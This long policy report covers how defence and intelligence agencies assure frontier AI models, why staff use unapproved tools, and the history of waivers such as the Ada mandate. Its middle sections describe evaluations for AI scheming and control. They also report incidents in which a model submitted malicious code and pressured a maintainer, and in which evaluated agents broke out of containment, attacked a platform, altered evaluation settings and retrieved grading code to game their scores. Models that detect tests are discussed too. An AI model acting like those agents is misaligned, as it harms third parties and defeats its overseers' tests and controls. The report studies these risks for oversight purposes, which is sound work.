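The framework leaves its users to choose the test methods, the reviewers and the required level of performance. A weak team could therefore complete every step by writing easy claims and choosing friendly reviewers. The Orange Book was too rigid, with fixed classes that suited few products, but it let buyers compare ratings. Kapusta and colleagues say programmes will need more detail, templates and examples before they can put the process into practice. The preparation phase also calls for details of the model's algorithms, architecture and use of data,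 which an agency buying a commercial frontier model may not be able to get.

### Apollo Research's tests for deliberate misbehaviour

If the team chose good tests, the framework would catch a model that is bad at its job. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, are concerned with a model that does the job well while pursuing something else. They wrote the memorandum for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend.

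The Pentagon's principles for AI include reliability and governability. A reliable system dependably does what its designers built it to do and avoids doing undesirable things. A governable system lets its users detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Scheming undermines both, because a model that hides its aims may look reliable until the stakes are high and may resist being switched off.

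No test, they say, can positively show that a model tends to behave as intended. Tests can only find cases where it does not. They therefore compare their proposal to a background check, in which investigators look for bad signs and clear a person when they find too few. At a minimum, evaluators would look for eight kinds of conduct:

- disabling the mechanisms that oversee it
- trying to copy itself elsewhere
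- underperforming on purpose
- sabotaging a task or system
- secretly reporting information to outsiders
- gaming the measure that scores it
- secretly using tools it has no permission to use
- lying on purpose

Control evaluations test governability by assuming that the model is untrustworthy and checking whether the safeguards around it still prevent harm. These safeguards might include monitoring the model's reasoning, requiring human approval for serious actions, or limiting what it can access. Testers act as a hostile model and try to cause harm despite the safeguards. The result is good evidence only if the testers are at least as capable at this as the model, and if the safeguards work as well in service as in the test. Both conditions get harder to meet as models improve.

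The tests would fit into two stages that the Pentagon already uses. Developmental testing takes place in a controlled setting, and only models that perform acceptably move on to operational testing under realistic conditions. Pistillo and Stix would start the second stage with unclassified data and routine tasks such as document automation, then gradually raise the stakes. If a monitor flagged something suspicious, testers would stop, save the conversation, and run thousands of simulations in the laboratory to see what the model might have done next.

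The largest change would be to the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, the document that sets out a programme's tests and thresholds in advance. It would list the scheming and control tests, the number of runs, the access and time that testers need, and the acceptable failure rate. Pistillo and Stix give a template sentence, with the numbers blank, that limits how many instances of a given behaviour experienced testers may find in a set number of hours. The acceptable rate would depend on the use and could be zero for warfighting. It would also depend on how the failure came about, since evaluators might tolerate some failures from a model that they had instructed and strongly pushed to pursue a bad goal, but none from a model that developed the goal by itself.

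Setting limits on failure rates before testing is an improvement, since it stops a programme from deciding afterwards that whatever it measured was acceptable. But nobody yet knows what the limits should be. Pistillo and Stix concede that there is no scientific way to identify a precise threshold, and they use the rates to exclude what is clearly intolerable. Testing also cannot show that the failure rate is zero, because even 3,000 tests without a failure leave a rate of 1 in 1,000 plausible.

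While official guidance was pending, Pistillo and Stix wanted the Pentagon to put the tests into contracts. Its 2025 deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were "other transaction" agreements, whose terms the two sides can negotiate freely. A prototype agreement counts as complete when an official finds that it met its success metrics, and the company can then receive a production contract. If those metrics included limits on scheming, a model that exceeded the limits would not go into production. Pistillo and Stix think this matters most for models that developers customise for classified work, because the public will probably never see those versions and outside researchers will not be able to examine them.

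Apollo earns its income from evaluations of this kind, so its advice would create demand for its own skills. The advice may still be right, but the list is narrow. A model that accidentally overlooks the one report contradicting the rest would pass all eight tests. An agency would need something like the 2025 framework to catch ordinary mistakes and something like Apollo's tests to catch deliberate ones.

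### Official standards in 2026

Pistillo and Stix wrote to inform guidance that the White House had already ordered in its 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan directed the Pentagon, two standards bodies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to refine the Pentagon's responsible-AI documents and publish an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies.

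That standard was to come under a directive signed on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president, and later amended to reflect the new administration's orders, according to ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The directive does more to organise oversight than to specify a test. It makes each agency's chief AI officer responsible for overseeing its AI work and assigns governance and risk management to a council of these officers. In March 2026 ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

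On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the military and intelligence agencies to assure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" through testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Officials still had to decide how to measure these qualities. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in a note to clients titled *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expected the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Small Wars Journal (2026) put the deadlines for follow-up directives at 90 to 120 days, or early October at the latest, and doubted whether testing can run in parallel with rapid adoption, since the two have historically traded off against each other.

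The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Before the IC Trusts AI* calls for intelligence agencies to have measurable evaluations, audit trails and a named owner for each risk. It also raises the question of what exactly a human reviewer should verify in a model's work. An agency that relies on human review as a safeguard has to answer this before it can test whether the safeguard works.

Britain has more detailed public rules. The UK Ministry of Defence introduced the term "assurance risk" for the risk that the assurance process will fall short because requirements are vague, traceability is poor or the system behaves unpredictably. Staff must not adopt the AI if this risk is too great. For systems with major risks or worse, they should record why they chose AI over an existing technology and get senior agreement. Whoever updates a system must test the old behaviour as well as the new, in case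 retraining has damaged it.

The ministry accepts individual wrong answers from some systems if the overall result is acceptable. Where AI replaces a person, the system's owner may argue that it is no riskier than the person was. An AI route planner, for instance, should fail no more often than the staff who used to plan the routes. Evaluators can test against that threshold if somebody has recorded how often the staff made mistakes.

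The rules exclude much everyday use, including common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the resulting material carries little risk. Users must still check the output. The rules do cover a language model in a personnel system. The ministry called them an "aiming point" because many supporting tools did not exist yet, and it let teams that could not comply plan a route to compliance.

By 2025 each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry had promised to review the rules at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. Meanwhile its leaders had become more impatient. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026), they aimed to provide frontier models at every classification as soon as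 possible. They also planned to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task".

Nobody can yet evaluate every model for every task, because that would take a test for each task and people who can judge the answers. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that it takes specialist judgement to tell whether AI works as intended, and recommends that Britain develop a market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms. The Ministry of Defence's rulebook noted in 2024 that the ministry had no set competency profiles for any AI-specific job.

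In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a "user-friendly" AI certification standard, due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The board's terms require NATO bodies to comply with the standard "once issued", but NATO lets member states choose whether to use the board's toolkits. It is unclear whether the board finished the standard. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed the key elements of an alliance-wide testing system as a goal.

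NATO's January 2026 digital strategy calls for faster use of AI "with consideration for" the 2021 principles, and for changes to security accreditation so that new products reach users sooner. European members had assumed that American systems would stay within these shared principles, but *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that US policy has since abandoned many of the concerns behind them. An alliance certificate would be most useful in this situation, but agreement on one is now harder to reach.

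*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German institute fortiss, describes a similar timetable problem, in which governments buy platforms over decades but AI models need updates within days or hours. It proposes a demonstration between 2027 and 2029 of incremental certification, which would let a system change without starting its approval again.

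### When the test itself goes wrong

All these schemes depend on tests, and events in 2026 weakened the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), found that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. Pistillo and Stix had warned a year earlier that realistic test situations were hard to build for this reason and needed continual updating.

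If a model recognises that it is being tested, evaluators cannot tell from its good conduct whether it would behave as well when unobserved. This does not prove that the model is hiding anything, since a person who knows that a fire drill is a drill may also behave sensibly in a fire.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario in which telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so an agency that assessed it with a questionnaire would have been reassured.

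Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also described the situation as a test more often. They may be better behaved, better at recognising a test, or both. The institute ran the original test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so the result does not show how the model would act as customers receive it. Because findings depend so much on the configuration, a certificate has to specify which one it covers.

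That same month, an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation failed to contain the company's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

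A test score means little if the model can access the scoring system. The NSA's kind of work therefore does more than protect secrets, because evaluators can trust a behavioural test only if the model is securely contained. The incidents also support the case for testing, since both sets of evaluators learned something about the models that a review of encryption and access controls would have missed. The tests used the realistic conditions that Pistillo and Stix want agencies to approach gradually.

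### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proof is one alternative to sampling as a source of evidence, and it has recently come to take much less work. The proofs that the Orange Book required for an A1 rating covered a system's design but not its code. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matched its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, took about 20 person-years, and assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly.

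AI now writes very large proofs in days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

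Agencies do not need to trust the AI that writes a formal proof, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects any faulty proof. Fast proofs also weaken Peter Neumann's objection that a proof of a whole system would come several versions too late. If AI agents could redo the proof overnight, each new version could have an up-to-date proof.

Both of those proofs are in mathematics, but the method also works for software. In *AutoVerus* (2024), Chenyuan Yang and colleagues used a language model to write correct proofs for more than 90 percent of 150 small tasks in the programming language Rust. Verifying a whole operating system is much harder, partly because somebody must first specify exactly what each component should do. But models have improved a lot since 2024, and the cost that made the Orange Book's upper classes impractical is likely to fall.

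An agency could use formal proof on the systems around a frontier model. It could prove that a gateway never passes a secret file to an unclassified network, that an agent cannot use a tool without permission, or that every action is logged. These are traditional functions of a reference monitor, and they are small enough to specify. The proofs would also strengthen Apollo's control measures, which are meant to work even if the model is hostile. However, the proofs would still depend on a correct specification, as McLean's System Z showed, and on hardware that behaves as they assume.

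The model's judgement is beyond proof for a different reason. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, and nobody can write one for "this summary leaves out nothing important", however little computation the proof would take. Researchers have proved narrow properties of small neural networks, for instance that slight changes to a particular image will not alter the label the network gives it. A frontier model is vastly larger, and its users want good advice about situations that nobody described in advance.

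For some of a model's output, correctness can be defined exactly, so an agency can check the output instead of the model. If a model writes a program, it can also supply a proof that the program meets its specification. If it drafts a delivery schedule, ordinary software can confirm that no lorry is in two places at once and that no load exceeds its limit. An agency can use an unreliable model for this work because the checker catches its mistakes. Intelligence assessments have no such checker, so evaluators rely on sampled tests, expert readers and what the analyst already knows.

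## Why staff use unapproved tools, and what institutions do about it

Shadow adoption is the use of unapproved tools by staff for their work. It can leave an agency with the drawbacks of an older tool and none of the protection, because staff may paste agency data into a public website. The certification lag creates much of the demand for unapproved tools, but it does not explain why some staff break the rules while others put up with them.

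### A limited budget for security

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They found that staff weigh the costs and benefits of complying and will put only a limited amount of effort into security, which the paper calls their compliance budget. When the rules demand more than that, staff start skipping some of them.

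Suppose an officer will tolerate 20 minutes of security work a day and already spends eight logging in to several systems, seven moving files on an encrypted drive, and five marking documents. The command then introduces a portal that keeps logging people out, which adds five minutes. The officer will probably drop whichever task takes the most time for the least visible benefit, perhaps the encrypted drive. A new rule can therefore cause people to break an unrelated one, and the office that wrote the new rule may never find out.

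*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger study, supports this account with 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey of 1,256 of its employees. Half the staff in the interview analysis shared passwords so colleagues could get into systems quickly, and 53 percent had put sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives. The company issued encrypted drives, but staff found them slower and sometimes too small.

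One survey question described a team that had to share a large set of files before a deadline. Some members lacked permission to open them, and fixing that would take about a week. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6 percent, was to email the restricted files to the whole group, even though the people who chose it rated the severity of the breach four out of five. In their comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, but the security risk as only possible.

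Kirlappos and colleagues separate this kind of choice from two other cases. Some employees saw no reason to comply because they misunderstood the risk, for example believing that nobody could recover a deleted file. Others could not comply because the approved drive was too small for the file. Training might help employees who misunderstand the risk, but not those whose approved tools cannot do the job.

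Managers often go along with the shortcuts because they reward finished work. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that would lose half its workforce every month if it carried out its threat to instantly dismiss anyone who breaks any of its main security rules.

Staff who break a rule may still care about security. For *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse interviewed 118 employees of a multinational company and found that some who could not follow the official rules devised their own protections. At the energy company, some people wiped their USB drives after each use. This was better than nothing, but security staff cannot correct the weaknesses of a measure they do not know about.

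All of this evidence comes from commercial companies. Military staff can go to prison for mishandling classified information, so they probably take fewer risks with it. Penalties for mishandling sensitive unclassified data are usually milder, and most office work involves data no more sensitive than that.

### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became a business school professor, studied how whole organisations stop following their own rules. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook found no single blunder that explained it. Written procedures required helicopters and fighters in the no-fly zone to use the same radio frequency, but helicopter crews had long used a different one, and the controllers had let them. The operation had run for three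 years without such an accident.

Snook called the slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Planners write rules for the worst case, when several groups have to coordinate closely. On ordinary days the rules seem excessive, so each group trims them to suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the trimmed version as the normal way to work. When something unusual does happen, each group acts as if the others were still following the written rules.

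| | Compliance budget | Practical drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who breaks the rule | People whose work the rule slows most | Whole teams, including careful members who think they are following normal practice |
| When | Before deadlines, or after new demands on their time | Gradually, over long periods without an accident |
| What would help | An approved tool that takes less effort | Regular checks of what teams do, followed by enforcing the rule or rewriting it |

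Kirlappos and colleagues heard staff reason that they had taken a shortcut many times and nothing bad had happened. In this way, one person's workaround for a slow tool can become a team's habit, which may continue after the tool improves.

### Private email at the State Department

When Colin Powell became US secretary of state in 2001, the department's email system reached only other department staff, and employees had no internet connection at their desks. Powell had a laptop put on a private line in his office and used a personal account to write to ambassadors, foreign ministers and his own staff. *Office of the Secretary* (2016), a review by the State Department's inspector general of how five secretaries handled email, records that he did not keep the messages, although department policy required him to.

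Powell also wanted every employee to have internet access and outside email, and the department introduced both while he was secretary, but staff kept using personal accounts. From the mailboxes of senior aides to Powell and his successor, Condoleezza Rice, the inspectors identified more than 90 employees who sometimes used personal email for official business. Habit may explain part of this, but the official equipment was also still poor. In 2011 a former head of policy planning wrote to Secretary Hillary Clinton that State's technology was "so antiquated" that nobody used a department laptop, and that even high officials routinely used home email to get work done.

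Hillary Clinton used only a personal email account, on a server at her home in New York, throughout her time as secretary of state from 2009 to 2013. She worked mainly from a BlackBerry, which she could not take into secure areas, and security staff had tried and failed to get her a secure government smartphone. The State Department's head of management liked the idea of a separate computer for checking email at her desk, but nobody set one up.

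Privacy was a consideration as well as convenience. In November 2010, when the department's system was not delivering Clinton's messages to staff, an aide suggested a department account. Clinton was open to a separate address or device but did not want "any risk of the personal being accessible". In August 2011 officials offered her a department BlackBerry with a working account, and pointed out that its email would be subject to freedom-of-information requests. Her deputy chief of staff rejected the idea of her carrying two devices, and the inspectors found no evidence that she ever got a department address.

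Clinton's private email server was a real security risk. In January 2011 the technician who ran it shut it down briefly because he believed someone was trying to break in. That March the department's security chief warned Clinton of a sharp rise in attempts to compromise senior officials' private accounts. In June a cable sent in her name advised every US embassy against using personal email for official business. Two technical staff had raised concerns about her account in late 2010, and one of them said their director told staff never to speak of it again.

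Lee and Jalonick (2019), in *38 people cited for violations in Clinton email probe*, report that the department's own review, finished in 2019, covered 33,000 emails and found 588 violations involving information that was classified at the time or became so later. It held 38 people responsible for 91 of them and could not assign fault for the rest. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), the investigators found no persuasive evidence of "systemic, deliberate mishandling". FBI specialists found no evidence that anyone had hacked the server. However, The Washington Times (2019) quotes the review's point that a private system lacks the department's network monitoring and intrusion detection. A break-in leaves fewer traces without them, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a department server.

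The FBI recommended no charges. The department recorded the violations in the files of those responsible, for consideration when they next sought a security clearance. It had been stricter with Scott Gration, the ambassador to Kenya, who in 2011 authorised himself and his embassy to use commercial email for daily business. The department sent a computer security specialist and then a cable telling him to stop. When he continued, it began disciplinary proceedings over this and other matters, and he resigned. The inspectors found no other case in which the department had started disciplinary proceedings against a senior official for relying on outside systems.

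The department usually turned down staff who asked permission. In 2012 it rejected a request to use an internet teleconference service, and it had blocked the file-sharing site Dropbox since 2011. A senior technology official told the inspectors that the department seldom found an outside tool "absolutely necessary", the standard for approval. Asking therefore usually just drew attention to a need that staff could meet quietly themselves.

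### Signal at the Pentagon

On 15 March 2025, US forces struck the Houthi movement in Yemen. About two hours before the first strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to send launch times, aircraft types and strike times to a group chat on Signal, a commercial encrypted messaging app. The chat had 19 members, mostly senior officials. One was the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake.

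The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the message repeated details from an email that the regional commander had marked secret and sent the evening before. Hegseth told the inspectors in writing that he had the authority to declassify such details and had made an unclassified summary. They agreed that he had the authority, but concluded that he had broken a department instruction that forbids using a personal phone for official business and sending nonpublic information through unapproved apps.

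The inspectors also found that Hegseth and his office had broken records law, because some messages were automatically deleted before anyone saved a copy. The law allows 20 days to forward such messages to an official account. Hegseth declined an interview and his office refused to hand over his phone, so the inspectors had to rely partly on the magazine's published transcript.

The magazine did not publish the details until after the strikes. The inspectors wrote that if the Houthis had obtained them in time, they might have countered the attack or moved their people and weapons, and American pilots could have been harmed. Signal's encryption did not prevent the leak because the group included someone who should not have been in it, and the app delivers messages to every member.

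The approved tools gave Hegseth most of what he needed. He spent that day in a secure room at his home with a communications aide and several secure ways to send the same details to the officials in the chat. Signal probably appealed because it let everyone join a quick group conversation on their own phones. Using it may also have become a habit. According to News From The States, eight officials told the inspectors that Hegseth had created several Signal groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business.

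Hegseth faced few consequences. His spokesman called the findings a "TOTAL exoneration", but Defense One (2025) pointed out that they were not. The inspectors' only recommendation in his case was that the regional command check how it marked paragraphs in classified documents. They made no recommendation about Signal because they considered his use of it one instance of a department-wide problem, which they covered in a companion report.

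DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven earlier investigations of staff who had used unapproved messaging tools. The reasons differed:

- At a hub in Romania that moved equipment to Ukraine, Air Force staff sent official information over personal devices because their command had not given them approved equipment for the job.
- Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some staff used unauthorised video apps and their own laptops because parts of the department were not ready for everyone to work from home.
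- Regional commands used outside apps to talk to foreign partners, some of whom could not use the Pentagon's systems.
- The director of the Defense Digital Service, a small technology unit, used an unauthorised app and let his staff use it. Four of his 11 subordinates said there was a perception that people used it to avoid freedom-of-information and record-keeping rules.

The first three fit the compliance budget, particularly the cases in which staff cannot comply at all. The last does not, if the perception was right, because approved systems keep records, and people who want to avoid leaving records would not switch to one because it was faster or easier to use. Clinton's concern about access to her personal messages raises a similar difficulty.

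The Pentagon had repeated its messaging rules in memos from 2016 to 2023, but staff kept breaking them. Its rules on exceptions also contradicted each other. The main instruction let the head of a service or agency approve an outside app, but a 2023 memo reserved final approval for the department's chief information security officer. The department updated the instruction in March 2025 without resolving the contradiction, and its technology office later acknowledged that the rules were confusing. Of the 48 recommendations in the seven investigations, 22 were still open in September 2025.

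### How strong the evidence is for AI

Public chatbots give staff a stronger reason to break the rules than messaging apps do, because a chatbot can save hours of work instead of minutes. Staff also have to give the chatbot the data they want it to work on, such as a report they want summarised.

In September 2023 the Space Force's chief technology and innovation officer, Lisa Costa, told staff in a memo to stop using web-based generative AI on government systems without approval, because of the risk to data. Bloomberg reported the pause that October. Nicolas Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, told Bloomberg that it affected at least 500 users of Ask Sage, his company's AI service for government. He had sales to lose, but his complaint illustrates how a broad ban can also block services built for government. The pause suggests that leaders worried about staff using public chatbots,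 but it does not show how many did.

In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon employees had connected their work computers to the Chinese servers of DeepSeek, a newly popular chatbot, for at least two days before the department blocked it. This is direct evidence of unapproved use on official machines, and it came to light because the Pentagon can monitor its own network. Bloomberg did not establish what the employees typed, and some may only have been curious.

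In January 2026 *Politico* reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The documents were not classified, and automated warnings flagged the uploads. This was not shadow adoption, because he had special permission to use ChatGPT while the Department of Homeland Security blocked it for most other staff. The case shows that institutions need to decide which files staff may put into a tool as well as who may use it.

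The Air Force's NIPRGPT is good evidence of staff demand for AI tools. The Air Force Research Laboratory opened the chatbot in June 2024 as an experiment on the Pentagon's unclassified network. About 700,000 people across the department used it, according to *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, an article from SOAA, an association for special operations forces, that draws on DefenseScoop's reporting. They were not shadow adopters, because NIPRGPT was a government system. But the Army blocked it on its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance. Soldiers might reasonably have wondered how dangerous it could be when airmen were still allowed to use it.

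Surveys of government staff give only indirect evidence. For *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), Jonathan Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services. Of these, 22 percent used a generative AI system, and only 32 percent thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. Staff without clear guidance may not know whether they are breaking a rule, which is how drift from the rules begins. The survey did not cover the armed forces, and it counted all use, approved or not.

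Evidence about staff using AI at home is even weaker. Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, was making an informed guess when she told Fox News that parts of the workforce were "probably" using AI on their home computers before GenAI.mil opened.

An official told Vincent in September 2026, speaking from experience, that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. The official was describing a gap in productivity and did not admit to handling official data at home. Plenty of an official's work, such as drafting a speech or comparing products on the market, uses only public information. The official was also arguing that the department should not oversell its progress, which gave them a reason to choose a striking comparison. The remark is good evidence of a motive for shadow adoption, but it doesn't show that the official acted on it.

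Managers can add to the pressure. Another official, who uses GenAI.mil, told Vincent that staff may not bring in finished work unless they have run it through AI at least once. The aim was to make people learn. But such a rule pushes staff to use AI without improving the approved tool, so anyone who finds the portal too limited for a task has a further reason to look elsewhere.

### Bans, blocking and approved substitutes

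A ban is quick and easy to issue, and it makes the rule clear. But it leaves the work as slow as before, so staff already at the limit of their compliance budget have no new reason to comply. The Pentagon's repeated memos on messaging apps had little visible effect. Bans work better when staff expect enforcement, but the two cases above suggest that senior officials have less reason to fear punishment than an ambassador does.

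Blocking a website enforces a ban only on machines that the institution controls. The Pentagon could cut off DeepSeek on its own network, but it cannot block a chatbot on an employee's private phone over a mobile connection. Security tools at work might flag a large upload, as they did with Gottumukkala's documents, but they would not detect one from that phone. A block can therefore reduce the use that an institution can detect while making the remaining use more dangerous.

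An approved substitute is the only one of these responses that meets the need. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users among the department's three million staff by the end of August 2026. That is a large number for a nine-month-old system, but it may include people who logged in once, and it does not measure how many of them had used public chatbots before or have since stopped using them.

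The launch also made the approved tool needlessly hard to trust. Staff learned of it from a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had sent it. Users told DefenseScoop that they had received no training, although the department had promised it. Some preferred the tools they already had. One defence official said that NIPRGPT, the Air Force's system, could do more than the early GenAI.mil tools, but it shut down on 31 December 2025, about three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. Replacing an approved tool with a weaker one can recreate the gap that the first tool had narrowed.

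Older cases give a better idea of what an approved substitute can do. At the energy company, the approved encrypted drives did not replace personal ones, because they were slower and smaller. The State Department did better with email once its own system improved. John Kerry, who became secretary in 2013, used some personal email at first but moved mainly to a department account after talking to his staff. Of the 30 people in his office who answered the inspectors' questionnaire, 11 still reported using personal accounts or devices for work, usually because their internet connection had failed while they were travelling. Eight said they forwarded or copied such emails to their official accounts. The numbers are small and self-reported, but they suggest that a good substitute limits unapproved use to situations where the substitute does not work. It also makes the remaining breaches less harmful,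 because staff have an official place to put the records.

For AI, those situations include work outside the office, tasks that need a connection to email or other software, and tasks that only the newest model can do. The 2025 companion report recommended approved communication tools that were easy to use and worked on mobile devices, and the same advice would suit chatbots. That advice would not help with staff who want to avoid leaving a record, so institutions still need audits and penalties for them.

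The department could investigate whether GenAI.mil has reduced unapproved use. Its network staff could compare traffic to public chatbots before and after December 2025, although a fall might only mean that people had switched to their phones. An anonymous survey could cover home use. Kirlappos and colleagues got frank answers because the companies they studied publicly promised no reprisals.

The Pentagon has resisted a similar exercise for messaging apps. When the inspectors asked its intelligence and security office to measure how many staff used the apps for official business, the office said it could not, citing limits on its authority and concerns about privacy. It offered to assess the risks and to ask supervisors two questions in a data call planned for 2027. The inspectors rejected this as too late and too limited.

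## Waivers and lowered standards before AI

Leaders can officially relax an unworkable rule that their staff may otherwise quietly break. They can grant a waiver, which is permission to use a system that has not met a requirement, or lower the requirement for everyone, as the government did for computer security with "C2 by '92". The Pentagon had done both for decades before 2026, when it set up a Barrier Removal Board to waive requirements for AI. In several of the older cases, the people who wanted the relaxation would not be the ones to suffer if it went wrong, and few of them arranged to find out whether it had.

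### The Ada mandate

By a widely cited estimate, the Pentagon had software in at least 450 programming languages and dialects in the 1970s. Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it. The Pentagon therefore organised the design of a single new language, Ada, for weapons and other equipment with built-in computers. It required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983, and in 1987 extended the rule to most of the software it bought or wrote.

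A project that wanted to use a language other than Ada needed a waiver. It had to choose from an approved list and show that its choice would be more cost-effective than Ada over the software's life. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), requests went to an assistant secretary of defense or a service's top acquisition official. These officials had approved most requests but granted only 31 waivers since 1992, 14 each for the Navy and the Air Force and three for the Army, so few projects can have asked. Yet by 1994, C, a popular commercial language that was never on the approved list, accounted for 22 percent of the mission-critical code in languages of Ada's general type. Some of that code may have been older than the rule, but the council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver process.

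Managers feared that requesting a waiver from the Ada requirement would reflect badly on them, while skipping the request carried little risk. GCN's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) noted that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped it. Other managers followed the requirement too literally and rejected useful screen-design tools because the tools did not produce Ada code. The offices that granted waivers coped partly because so many projects never applied, and the council thought they lacked the expertise to judge the number of requests that full compliance would have brought.

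Ada also limited projects' access to commercial products. Fewer than 5 percent of professional programmers in the United States used it. Makers of commercial components usually supported C first, and Ada support often came months or years later and cost more. A project that followed the rule therefore often had to wait for commercial components, even when it had no review to wait for.

The National Research Council recommended keeping the Pentagon's Ada requirement for warfighting software, where it judged that Ada gave higher quality at a lower lifetime cost, and dropping it where commercial products dominated, as in logistics and finance. It also wanted the Pentagon to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools or abandon the requirement. The council admitted that the project data were too incomplete to settle the matter on their own. Two committee members came from companies that sold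 Ada products, which may have made the committee more favourable to Ada.

Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had asked for the study, went further than its advice. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), a memorandum of 29 April, he ended the Ada requirement for all software, including weapons software, and told projects they no longer needed waivers. "It's about time", one supplier told Keller, a trade journalist. A vice president of Rational, which sold Ada tools, thought the language might benefit once engineers no longer resented having to use it.

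The repeal was probably right for office and logistics software, because good commercial products already existed. Its effect on weapons is unknown. Paige asked projects to document their choice of language, but his memorandum did not order the department-wide data collection that the council had recommended. Lockheed Martin later wrote most of the F-35 fighter's software in C++ and delivered it years late, but without comparable data nobody can tell whether the language mattered. The repeal also left the armed forces with 50 million lines of Ada code in weapons and related systems, which would need maintenance for decades with fewer tools and programmers.

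### Perry's memorandum

Three years earlier, Defense Secretary William Perry had reversed the purpose of the waiver for most other standards. According to the White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*, the Pentagon had 31,000 specifications and standards that prescribed in minute detail how manufacturers should make and test military items. A military specification for a radio might prescribe its parts and how to solder them, whereas a performance specification would state its range, battery life and the temperatures it must survive, and leave the rest to the maker.

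In the Department of Defense memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (29 June 1994), Perry told buyers to use performance specifications, or non-government standards if that was impractical. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver". This reversed the earlier requirement, under which a project needed permission to depart from military practice. Perry exempted naval nuclear propulsion, whose director kept the right to choose its standards. He also told the services to replace some government testing and inspection with manufacturers' own process controls, so the Pentagon had less independent evidence about products as well as less control over their design.

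The new rule conflicted with the old one because Ada was itself a military standard. Read literally, the two rules could mean that a project needed one waiver to avoid Ada and another to require it. A Pentagon memorandum that Bassman posted to an online discussion group acknowledged "some confusion" and restated that new custom software must be in Ada.

Perry wanted lower prices and access to technology. Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996) quotes him as saying that the Pentagon could not afford a separate defence industry and was missing commercial advances. The magazine reported expected savings of nearly $1 billion a year. A later Department of Defense memorandum extended the policy to existing contracts because some factories were running several government-imposed quality systems for the same purpose.

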